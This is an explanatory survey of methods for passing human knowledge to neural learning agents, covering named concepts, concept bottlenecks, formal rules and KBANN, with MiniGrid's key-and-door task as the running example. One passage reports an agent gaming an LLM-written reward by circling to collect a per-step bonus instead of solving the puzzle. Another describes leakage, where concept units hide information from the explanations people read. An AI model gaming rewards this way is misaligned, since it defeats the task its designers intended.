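# Supplying human knowledge to neural learning agents through shared concepts, formal languages and natural language

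## Why human knowledge does not fit directly into a neural network

A neural learning agent is a program that chooses its actions with a neural network and improves by adjusting the network's numbers. It may play a game, steer a robot or operate a computer. The people around it usually know a lot about the task already, such as which tool does which job, what has to happen first and what is dangerous. Standard training makes little use of this knowledge. The agent tries things, receives a reward when it succeeds, and has to work out the rest from that. Researchers have therefore built ways to pass knowledge to an agent, and to get readable information back from it, using named concepts, formal rules, ordinary sentences and demonstrations. All of these methods have to connect the concepts in which people state what they know to the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned, and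 nobody assigned those numbers a meaning.

### The key-and-door task

A small puzzle shows the gap. DoorKey is part of MiniGrid, a free collection of grid worlds for testing learning algorithms. According to the official description, Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green goal square. At each step it can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick something up or toggle the object in front of it, such as a door. (Two further actions, drop and done, have no use here.) It receives a patch of seven by seven tiles, each encoded as three numbers for the kind of object, its colour and its state. A door's state is 0 if open, 1 if closed and 2 if locked. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). The reward for everything else, including picking up the key and opening the door, is 0. MiniGrid also has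 lava tiles. Under the rules in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), stepping into lava ends the episode with zero reward. The key-and-door task is DoorKey with some lava on the floor.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state contains everything that affects what happens next, including the agent's position and direction, the key's location, whether the door is locked and how many steps have passed. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, and learning means finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible. The agent observes only its patch of the grid, not the full state, so a good policy may also have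 to depend on earlier observations.

In these terms, "the key opens the door" is a statement about transitions. If the agent faces the locked door and holds the key, toggling leads to a state where the door is open with probability 1. Without the key, the probability is 0.

When the policy is a neural network, the 147 numbers of the patch enter as a vector x. A layer multiplies x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies a simple function σ to each entry, giving h = σ(Wx + b). The vector h is the layer's activation for that input. Further layers transform h in the same way, and the last one produces a probability for each action. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the agent acts, but the activations change with every observation. A representation is the form in which a system stores information about its situation, and this network's representation is its activations.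 If the network stores whether the agent has the key, that information is somewhere in h.

### What a person knows and a learner has to find

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much ordinary knowledge helps people solve a puzzle of this kind. They built a platform game with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy, and recruited 120 people to play each version without instructions. In the normal version, players finished in 1.8 minutes on average, and nearly all of them went to the key before the door. When the researchers replaced the pictures with plain coloured blocks but kept the same rules, the average rose to 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. When they hid every visual cue about what was an object, what could bear weight and which things were alike, players needed 20 minutes and died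 about 40 times, compared with 3.3 times in the normal version.

The same group ran a learning algorithm on a smaller game. People finished it in under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses, and took twice as long after the researchers scrambled its textures. The algorithm needed about 4 million actions with either set of textures, because a picture of a ladder or a fire carried no information for it.

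Algorithms have improved since 2018, but a standard learner still fails at DoorKey once the grid grows a little. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PPO, a common method that nudges the policy toward actions that turned out better than expected. The agents succeeded in 99.8 percent of their final episodes on a five-by-five grid, but only 2.3 percent on an eight-by-eight grid. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports averages between 0 and 0.5 percent for plain PPO on the larger grid, even with the whole grid visible. A bonus for varied behaviour raised them to between 1 and 26 percent, depending on the network. The task is hard because the necessary actions work in so few states. The agent can pick up the key only in the very few states where it stands facing it, and can open the door, as *Hardness in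 Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out, in exactly one. An agent that acts more or less at random seldom completes these steps in order, and until it does, it receives zero reward in every episode.

Human knowledge removes the obstacle. When Wang and colleagues added rewards a person had designed around the steps of the task, the same learner on the same eight-by-eight grid reached 100 percent. Extra reward alone was not enough, since the learner stayed below 1 percent with a general-purpose bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, at all three strengths they tried.

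Reward conveys knowledge poorly because the agent receives a number without the reason for it. In one run, a large language model (a network trained on text) wrote a reward function that gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles collecting the bonus and solved the puzzle about 5 percent of the time. Human knowledge is also not always right for the task. Dubey and colleagues made a game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

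### Why the sentence has no place in the weights

Suppose someone wants to avoid both the trial and error and the hand-tuned rewards by putting "the key opens the door" directly into the network. MiniGrid supplies a sentence with every observation, "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", but the usual set-up discards it and passes on only the tile numbers, because a network built for tile numbers has no input for words. The knowledge would then have to go into the weights, and the person would have to work out which ones to change.

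A policy network maps observations to actions and has no separate part for storing facts about transitions. To act as if a sentence such as "the key opens the door" were true, it must output different actions in many states, moving the agent toward the key until the agent has it and toward the door afterwards. The sentence does not specify these actions, which can be worked out only by combining it with the goal and the layout of the grid.

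The weights also lack a fixed layout. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the changes to a network's weights that do not affect its behaviour. In a network with two weight matrices, W₂σ(W₁x), swapping rows 3 and 40 of W₁ and columns 3 and 40 of W₂ leaves the output the same for every input, because σ applies the same function to every hidden unit and the second swap undoes the first. The units in a layer of 64 can be ordered in 64 factorial ways, roughly 10⁸⁹, without changing the output. Row 3 may therefore respond to keys in one trained network but not in another.

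Even within a single trained network, where the order of the neurons is fixed, there is often no single unit for a concept such as "key". Networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives this as a main reason why nobody can read weights the way one reads a program, because each neuron contributes to several features and its contribution depends on the context. However, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to pull features apart. This helps people read a network after training, but it doesn't tell them where in the network to write a fact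 they want to add.

### The Advice Taker

John McCarthy described this problem before deep learning, in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). He observed that a small change at a high level of abstraction has no simple counterpart in machines that learn by trying out behaviours, including "nerve nets". He compared this to heredity by blueprint, where a random alteration would usually produce a wart or parts that fail to meet. He instead proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve by making statements to it. They would need to know no more about its internal workings than they need to know about a person's to teach that person.

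McCarthy wanted the statements to be mostly declarative. An imperative for fetching a key, such as "turn left, go forward twice, pick up", can be executed quickly and requires no prior knowledge, but it is useless if the key is somewhere else. The machine can derive the consequences of a declarative such as "the key opens the door" itself and combine the statement with what it has already stored. Declaratives also depend less on the order in which the instructor thinks of them.

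The Advice Taker was to store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, so new knowledge could be added as another sentence. Decades of research followed from that design. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with representations whose parts combine without limit and transfer between tasks. They also say it disappointed because designers made the symbols by hand, and what a symbol meant depended on what its designer had in mind, with no connection to pixels or sensor readings. Neural networks learn from such data, but they have no store of sentences to which a new one could be added.

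### The case for an interface of symbols

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways people and systems of this kind could communicate. People could learn the machine's internal representation, both sides could exchange raw data such as images, videos and recorded movements, or both could use symbols that people already understand.

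A symbol here is a word or token that stands for a concept, and a concept is a property or relation that a person can name, such as "holding the key". It matters that people already understand the symbols. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in holding that a symbol means something *to someone*, and only by agreement. A pattern of activation that appears whenever the agent has the key may be useful to the network, but it is not a symbol for a user who never agreed on what it stands for. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore expect little from abstractions that a system invents for its own efficiency.

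They quickly reject the first possibility as a poor way for people to design their own future, because communication should suit the humans. They object to raw data because of the effort it demands. To convey "the key opens the door" through recordings alone, a person would have to show runs with and without the key, from enough positions that the learner does not conclude that the wall colour or the route opens the door, and then hope it had learned the rule. They accept that people could in principle express such preferences by comparing recordings, but think the method is cumbersome for knowledge that people can put into words. For skills that people have but cannot describe, they allow for demonstrations and marked-up images alongside the symbols. They argue all this from experience and did not measure anyone's effort, so the size of the advantage remains an empirical question.

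The case for a symbolic layer between person and agent does not depend on whether intelligence requires symbols. In the proposed architecture, the agent makes decisions with whatever internal models it has, neural or otherwise, and the symbolic layer translates the person's advice for the agent and the agent's explanations for the person. The layer also tracks what the person believes about the agent, because people base their advice on those beliefs. For example, someone who assumes that the agent can see the whole grid may say "get the key" without saying where it is.

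Kambhampati and colleagues name three problems that the layer brings with it.

- *Approximation.* The system has to express its reasons, and interpret advice, in the vocabulary available. A network may respond to a graded mixture of distance to lava, heading and time left. If the vocabulary holds only "next to lava", the explanation will be "it turned because it was next to lava", which is roughly right.
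- *Assembling and grounding the vocabulary.* Someone has to supply the list of concepts and then tie each to data, for example by training a classifier on cases where the concept applies and cases where it does not. The result should match the user's understanding of the word, and it will make mistakes.
- *Expansion.* The list will have holes. In MiniGrid a key opens only doors of its own colour, a rule given in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019). A vocabulary without colours cannot express why a blue key fails at a yellow door, and the system may settle on some wrong explanation that its words do allow instead of asking for a new one.

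Santoro and colleagues want learning systems to acquire symbols as people do, through extensive interaction with humans in which both sides settle and revise meanings. They doubt that a designer can fix those meanings in advance. Large language models have since moved partway toward this, and they accept "the key opens the door" as typed. The first layer then turns the sentence into activations, so finding out whether the network's state carries what the writer meant still requires examining vectors.

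### From vectors to logic

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) arranges interfaces on a scale from the latent vectors inside a network to formal logic, with natural language in between. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, and RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. For the key and the door, the scale runs as follows.

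| Form | The key and the door in that form | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vectors | The activation h while the agent holds the key | Captures fine statistical detail; people can barely inspect or change it |
| Weakly structured | A group of neurons that is active when a key is in view | Some organisation, but no defined meaning |
| Graphs and causal models | An arrow from "has key" to "door opens" | People can alter one part, and neural components can still use it |
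| Natural language | "The key opens the door" | Easy to write and able to carry intentions; leaves open which key and which door |
| Programs and structured data | `opens(K, D) :- key(K), door(D), same_colour(K, D).` | Explicit parts that combine; often fails on a single slip of syntax |
| Formal logic | For every key k and door d of the same colour, k opens d | One unambiguous meaning; a person often has to write it by hand |

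Communication from human to machine and from machine to human can fall at different points on Chiatti and colleagues' scale. They give the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, which can take a new lemma from a user in a formal language but cannot explain why another lemma might be worth trying. The scale is qualitative and does not measure how much a given interface conveys, and moving toward more readable forms does not reliably help the learner. Wang and colleagues gave English descriptions of game events to the language model that wrote their reward functions. Removing the descriptions made no difference on the eight-by-eight DoorKey grid. On KeyCorridor, a related puzzle, success was 87 percent without the descriptions and 55 percent with them, but there were only five runs each, with new reward functions written for every run, so chance could account for much of that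 gap.

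## Human concepts as a shared vocabulary and how they are tied to data

Rules, causal graphs and English sentences about the key and the door all use named concepts. To apply any of them, an agent needs a way to determine from its current observation whether a concept such as "holding the key" applies. This mapping from observations to a concept is the concept's grounding. The concepts that a person and a system can both use to communicate form their shared vocabulary. If the system treats "holding the key" as true whenever a key is in view, the phrase refers to different situations for the person and the system, and sound advice can lead to wrong actions.

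### From a list of concepts to classifiers

The usual way to tie concepts to data is to train a classifier for each concept on a list, using positive and negative examples. Each classifier takes an observation and outputs the probability that its concept applies. A policy, planner or written rule then uses these probabilities instead of the raw observation.

Kambhampati and colleagues expect the list of concepts to come from users, developers or documents about the domain, and suggest spreading the effort by building concept databases that many systems share. Existing object detectors are often good enough for everyday words such as "door", because the crowd workers who labelled their training images mostly agree with other people about what those words mean. Specialist terms need new examples from the people who use them.

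A long list of concepts is hard to read, but a short one may leave out something the agent needs. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, judge a list by the states it cannot distinguish. If the list has "facing the door" but not "holding the key", then standing at the locked door looks the same with or without the key, although the right action differs. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The distance between two states is the largest difference in Q over all actions, D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|. The error ε of a list is the largest distance between any two states it cannot distinguish.

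A policy that uses only the listed concepts then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best possible policy, where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The guarantee is loose, since at γ = 0.99 it multiplies ε by 20,000, but the selection method built on it did well in practice. For MiniGrid, the researchers started from 44 yes-or-no concepts about the positions of the agent, key and door, the agent's direction, nearby obstacles and whether the door was open. The method earned 28 percent more reward than the best of three simpler selection rules when it could keep a quarter of the concepts and had perfect classifiers.

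### Concept bottleneck models

The classifiers can also be part of the network that makes the decision. A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units correspond to named concepts, and the network makes every prediction from the values of those units. One part of the network, g, turns the input x into concept values ĉ = g(x), and another part, f, turns those values into the prediction ŷ = f(ĉ). In the key-and-door task, g might output values for "holding the key", "door open", "facing the door" and "lava ahead", and f would choose the action using only those four numbers.

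The idea is older than deep learning's success, but early versions were less accurate than ordinary networks. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave a general method for applying it to modern networks. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and trained the network on examples labelled with both the right answer y and the true concept values c. The loss L_Y measures the error in the answer, and the loss L_C measures the error in each concept. They compared three ways of training.

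- *Independent (separate) training.* g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept values. Only after training does f receive g's imperfect outputs.
- *Sequential training.* g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- *Joint training.* g and f learn together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), summed over the examples. A large λ keeps the units close to the named concepts. A small λ lets them drift if that improves the answer.

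Koh and colleagues tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. For each X-ray, the network estimated ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint, and then a severity grade from 0 to 3. For each bird, it estimated 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then picked one of 200 species. The X-ray figures below are root-mean-square errors, roughly the typical distance from the true value.

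| Training | Error in X-ray grade | Wrong species | Error in X-ray concepts | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where radiologists use the ten findings to assign the grade. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-ray data matched the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy, though joint training recovered most of the loss. The bottleneck helped, however, when the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds, compared with 48.2 percent for the joint and independent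 models. Wing colour occurs across many species and therefore many backgrounds, so g was less likely to confuse the colour with the background.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Since f uses only the concept values, a person can overwrite one of them and let f compute a new answer. This is called a concept intervention, and it changes a value inside the model but nothing in the world. For example, if g gives "holding the key" a low value while the agent has the key, the person can set it to 1, and the agent may stop searching and go to the door.

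Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in true values from the dataset. Correcting two findings per X-ray cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others with no corrections but did best with all ten findings corrected, as expected, because its f had learned from true values. Designers might add a direct connection from input to answer to make up for missing concepts, but this would undermine the method, because information about the key could then bypass the corrected unit and reach the answer.

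These simulations assume a person who knows the true value and never makes mistakes. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) criticizes work on concept bottlenecks for promising interpretability but rarely testing it in studies with people. It is therefore mostly unknown how much a tired radiologist or a hurried robot operator would gain.

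### Finding a concept in a network already trained

A bottleneck needs its vocabulary before training starts. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed a way to look for a concept in a network that is already trained. Their method runs examples with and without the concept through the network, records the activation h at some layer, and fits a linear classifier, w·h + b, to separate the two groups. The vector w, which points from "absent" toward "present", is the concept activation vector. Moving h slightly along w and measuring how the output changes shows how sensitive the network is to the concept.

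This method needs no retraining, and a person can add a concept at any time with a modest set of examples. But the method works only if the network happens to encode the concept along some direction. Koh and colleagues fitted such classifiers to the ordinary network, and these got 9.3 percent of bird attributes wrong, nearly three times as many as the bottlenecks (last row of the table). Koh and colleagues also objected that even an accurate classifier does not show how to change one concept inside the network without affecting the rest.

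Researchers have since tried to do this in language models by adding a multiple of a concept vector to the activations while the model generates text. This often works, but according to *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), existing methods are very brittle. Hundreds of concepts seemed to have no effect on the text until the researchers slightly changed which tokens and layers they extracted the vectors from, so failing to find a concept is weak evidence that a network lacks it.

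*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the search for concept directions by building them into the model. Each concept c has a vector K_c that the model uses in its computation. To steer the text toward a concept, one scales K_c to length 1, giving e_c, and adds s·e_c to the activation h at every layer from a chosen one onward, where s sets the strength. Named concepts require labels during training. The model also forms other concepts without labels, and a person has to work out afterwards what those stand for.

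### Bottlenecks in language models and agents

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), the units of a concept layer identify a prompt's topic with accuracy within 1 percent of a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned only for that task. Increasing the activation of the "sport" unit makes the model write about sport. A reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers during training, can use the same design. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), the reward model rates qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then derives its preference from those ratings.

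Labels are the main expense, so the reward-model project collects only the human labels that are expected to be most informative. Other projects use language models to write the labels, which is cheap but unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) estimates how uncertain each such label is so that training can take it into account. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) has a language model learn its own concept dimensions at several layers instead of using a list of concepts. *Prism* (2026) gives a Go-playing agent numbered concepts of this kind. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo, but only 51.8 percent when the researchers substituted random legal moves wherever concept 16 was active. Doing the same for concept 47, which was active twice as often, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 points. Such experiments show that a concept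 matters to the agent's play, but they don't give it a meaning that a person could use in advice, so numbered concepts are not yet a shared vocabulary.

Labelling is harder still for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it passes through millions of states and visits different ones as it improves. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem, using an image version of DoorKey with twelve concepts. It used labels for 300 observations, compared with 4 million for an earlier method that trains everything together on the loss L = L_RL + λ L_C, where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. LICORICE runs the current policy and keeps a random sample of the observations to avoid collecting near-identical neighbours. It then trains several concept predictors and requests labels for the observations on which they disagree most. With those labels it updates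 g, freezes it, and trains f with PPO, the learning method that failed on the larger DoorKey grid without help. It then repeats the cycle with the improved policy.

The DoorKey agent reached 99 percent of the reward that PPO earned when given the true concept values, and got 5 percent of the concepts wrong. Without the random sampling, the reward fell to 78 percent and the concept error rose to 20 percent. When Ye and colleagues replaced the perfect labels with ones from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could read images, the agent got 31 percent of the concepts wrong and reached 83 percent of the reward. They also simulated corrections by hand, and in one case the agent changed its action as soon as they corrected one concept, whether the door was open.

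### What classifier errors do

Kambhampati and colleagues call any learned grounding "noisy at best". Errors compound when a rule needs several concepts to be right at once. Suppose a rule for opening the door depends on five concepts, each classifier is right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. All five are right with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so the rule receives at least one wrong value in nearly one observation in four. With twelve concepts, the probability that all are right falls to 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. If a person checks two of the five concepts by hand, only three uncertain values remain, and the probability that all five are right rises from 0.77 to 0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

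The DoorKey agent made errors at about this rate and lost almost no reward. Many errors are harmless because, for example, the key's position stops mattering once the door is open. The policy had also learned from the classifiers' actual outputs, so it could adapt to consistent errors. If a labeller always places the key one column too far to the left, f can learn to aim one column to the right. This may be why the agent with GPT-4o's labels performed so well. A handwritten rule cannot adapt like this, because its author relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. However, once the agent has learned to act correctly on a wrong concept value, a person who corrected that value would mislead it.

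An average accuracy of 95 percent also doesn't show where the errors fall. DoorKey has exactly one position from which the agent can open the door, so a classifier for "ready to open the door" that always answered no would be right almost all the time but useless. Raman and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the classifiers are perfect, someone who could choose where the errors occur could always make the two most different states look the same. Random errors do less harm. Two states that differ in one concept receive different labels if the classifier is right about both or wrong about both, which at 95 percent accuracy has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

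In their experiments, classifiers of that accuracy were enough to reach 93 percent of the reward range in MiniGrid, but not to get good results in the game Pong or in a simulation of insulin dosing. The tolerable error rate therefore has to be determined for each task. It must be lower when an automaton stores the classifiers' outputs, because one false "has key" can then affect the rest of the episode.

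### Leakage

In many bottlenecks, the units output graded numbers rather than a plain yes or no, so a single unit can carry more than one piece of information. For example, a jointly trained agent's unit for "holding the key" might output 0.91 when there is lava on the left and 0.97 when there is lava on the right. A person would read both as yes, but f can learn to use the difference to avoid the lava. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that concept units carry information that nobody labelled. The agent may perform very well, but its explanations leave out the lava, and a person who sets the unit to exactly 1 erases the information about where the lava is.

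Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight. Replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error, so f had relied on something other than the concepts as people define them. Leakage would produce this result, but so would unfamiliarity, because this f had never received true values in training. The bird results fit the same suspicion, since joint training, which may alter the concepts to suit the task, made the fewest species errors of the bottleneck models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used tools that highlight the parts of an image to which a unit responds. The highlighted parts did not correspond to anything meaningful for the concepts, which is more direct evidence that the labels on the units can mislead.

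Independent training prevents f from learning such a code, because f learns only from true values. It also lowers accuracy somewhat when nobody intervenes. People can also intervene during training. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a skin-cancer system in which people remove features that should play no part in the diagnosis. The extent of leakage in reinforcement learning agents is an open question. The dissertation on sudden environmental change raises this question for concepts that depend on one another; for example, "door open" depends on the agent having had the key.

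### Reasoning shortcuts

Because concept labels are expensive, a system may be trained with written knowledge instead. It receives inputs, right answers and a rule that connects concepts to answers, and it has to find concepts from which the rule gives the right answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains why the system can learn the wrong concepts even with a correct rule and unlimited clean data.

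One example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network estimates the probability of each concept from a camera image, and the system uses these estimates to compute the probability of stopping. If the network gives 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and the two are treated as independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. Swapping the two estimates gives the same result. Because training rewards only correct stopping, a network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light scores as well as one that identifies both correctly. This is called a reasoning shortcut, where the system reaches correct answers that are consistent with the rule but ties its concepts to the wrong things in the image.

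The same thing happens with sums of handwritten digits. Suppose a network is trained on images of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. If it reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, it still gets both sums right. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) precisely defines a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of probabilities to concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but differs from the true one. Further training cannot remove the shortcut because it already achieves the best possible score on the training objective.

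The error appears when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will then drive on even when a pedestrian is there. An agent in the key-and-door task could fail in the same way after learning "do not go forward if there is lava or a locked door ahead" from correct moves alone. If it does not distinguish lava from locked doors, a new rule that it may approach a door once it has the key will send it into the lava. Accuracy on the original task does not reveal the error, and people are inclined to trust the concepts' names because in an ordinary program a variable called "pedestrian" means what the programmer intended.

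*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways of exchanging concepts that leave every constraint satisfied. A program can list these exchanges for a small problem and add constraints until none is left. In the digit example, adding 4 + 4 = 8 forces the network to read 4 correctly, and therefore 5 as well. But more pictures of cars stopping would not separate pedestrians from red lights, because the rule treats them alike in every picture. Separating them requires another task in which they differ, or some direct labels. Marconato and colleagues review a dozen or so remedies and conclude that no effective remedy yet avoids substantial labelling.

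### Learning what "left of" means

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for relations between objects. Its agent plays Atari games partly by logical rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". The correct grounding of "left of" depends on the game. In *Kangaroo*, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform, whereas in *Seaquest*, a diver to the right can be higher or lower than the player. Earlier systems of this kind relied on an expert to program each relation for each game.

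GRAIL learns the relations between objects. For each relation, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical offset between two objects, scaled to the size of the screen, and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. The rules compute the action from these values in a way that lets the networks be trained on reward. With reward alone, the networks could swap the meanings of "left" and "right", so a large language model first writes a rough definition of each relation as a short program. During training, an extra loss penalises differences between the learned relation and this definition at 49 × 49 offsets. The weight of this loss can shrink toward zero as training goes on, so that the details are learned from experience in the game.

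The agent first learned the relations in simplified games without enemies. The table gives its average score in those games, with ranges for two language models. The expert figures come from an earlier paper.

| Source of the spatial relations | *Kangaroo* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed by an expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by a language model and left unchanged | 910 to 1,112 | 559 to 783 |
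| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL | 3,540 to 3,625 | 874 to 981 |

In *Kangaroo*, the language model's definitions and reward were each of little use alone, but together they nearly matched the expert. In *Seaquest*, reward alone did about as well as the two combined. In a third game, *Skiing*, the differences were small, and one version of GRAIL scored below the unchanged definitions it started from.

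The researchers then froze the relations and trained the agent on the full games, using a neural policy alongside the rules, with mixed results. In *Kangaroo*, GRAIL had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the game's goal 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with the expert's relations. In *Seaquest*, the agent with the expert's relations scored highest but never rescued a full set of divers, while GRAIL rescued a full set about once per episode. These figures are averages over three training runs.

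GRAIL automates only part of the work. A language model wrote the rules, the list of relations was fixed in advance, and object positions came from the game's memory instead of the picture. Some relations were also wrong despite decent scores. "Left of the ladder" was sometimes true for a ladder on another platform, and "on the ladder" was biased toward the top platform, where the largest reward was. These errors happened mostly when the extra loss had little weight. But in *Kangaroo* the agent also reached more goals as its relations moved away from the language model's definitions, so increasing the weight is not a simple fix. In *Skiing*, "left of the flag" came to mean to the left and a little ahead, which suits a downhill run. Someone reading the rule would miss this without a map of where the relation holds.

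### When the concepts come from text

The grounding problem takes another form with documents, where a language model replaces the image classifier. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes that language models in public administration should extract facts from an applicant's file and pass them to a Bayesian network, rather than decide cases themselves. A Bayesian network is a graph of named variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. Experts would design the graph, and an applicant could dispute a particular variable in it. If the extracted facts conflict, such as "unemployed" alongside signs of a regular income, the network would prompt the language model to check the file again.

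Leonelli then describes a thought experiment in which a sound network of this kind could still get a relation backwards. Some conditions, such as the intent that criminal liability requires, have to be inferred from a written account. If the extraction step systematically misses the relevant language, the probabilities estimated from its output can make the condition *more* likely when the text seems to lack any sign of it.

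Suppose the extractor flags only 20 of 100 files with intent, because most describe it indirectly, and 40 of 100 files without intent, because it misreads sentences such as "he did not intend to hurt anyone". Intent is then present in 20 of the 60 flagged files (33 percent) and 80 of the 140 unflagged files (57 percent). A network with these figures treats a flag as evidence against intent, even though every arrow in the graph is correct.

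Leonelli recommends entering extracted facts into the network only as soft evidence, which shifts probabilities without setting them to 0 or 1. This limits the damage from an occasional mistake but does not correct the inversion, because even soft evidence shifts the probability in the wrong direction. In the example, a flag halves the odds of intent. The structure of the graph does not reveal the error, so someone has to read a sample of the files and compare them with what the extractor reported.

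## Rules and partial models written in a formal language

Once a person and an agent share concepts such as "has key" and "lava ahead", the person can combine them into rules. A formal language gives each rule a single meaning, but the designer must still decide where to put the rule in the learner so that it changes what the learner does. This choice matters most when the rule is wrong, because training can correct it in some places but not in others.

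| Where the rule enters | What it does in the key-and-door task | If the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network weights | A new hidden unit raises the value of toggling when the agent faces the door with the key | Training can weaken or change the unit |
| Loss term | Training penalises the network for valuing toggling too low in that situation | The penalty keeps distorting the values unless its weight falls |
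| Reward | The agent earns extra reward for getting the key | The agent may learn to collect the extra reward instead of solving the task |
| Allowed actions | The agent cannot step forward when lava is ahead | The agent never finds out |
| Starting policy | The agent begins by toggling whenever it faces the door with the key | The learned policy gradually takes over |
| Partial model | The agent starts with the prediction that toggling with the key opens the door | Experience can correct the values computed from it |

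### Writing rules into the weights

In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows in advance which units respond to keys. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, got around this by building the network from the rules, so that they knew what its units stood for. Their method, KBANN, turns the facts that the rules mention into input units, intermediate conclusions into hidden units and final conclusions into output units. A rule for the key-and-door task might be:

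`toggle :- has_key, facing_door, not(door_open).`

This rule recommends toggling if the agent has the key, faces the door and the door is not already open. The unit for "toggle" multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get n. Its activation is 1/(1 + e^−(n − b)), where b is a threshold. KBANN gives each plain condition the weight ω and each negated condition −ω, and sets b = (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of plain conditions. Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 worked well. This rule has two plain conditions, so b = 1.5 × 4 = 6.

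When the agent has the key and faces a closed door, n = 4 + 4 = 8 and the activation is 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. Without the key, n = 4 and the activation is 0.12. If the door is open, the negative weight lowers n from 8 to 4, again giving 0.12. The unit is therefore active only when the rule applies. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each its own hidden unit, and any one of these can activate the unit above. If all their conditions fed into one unit, half the conditions of one rule and half those of another could together activate it.

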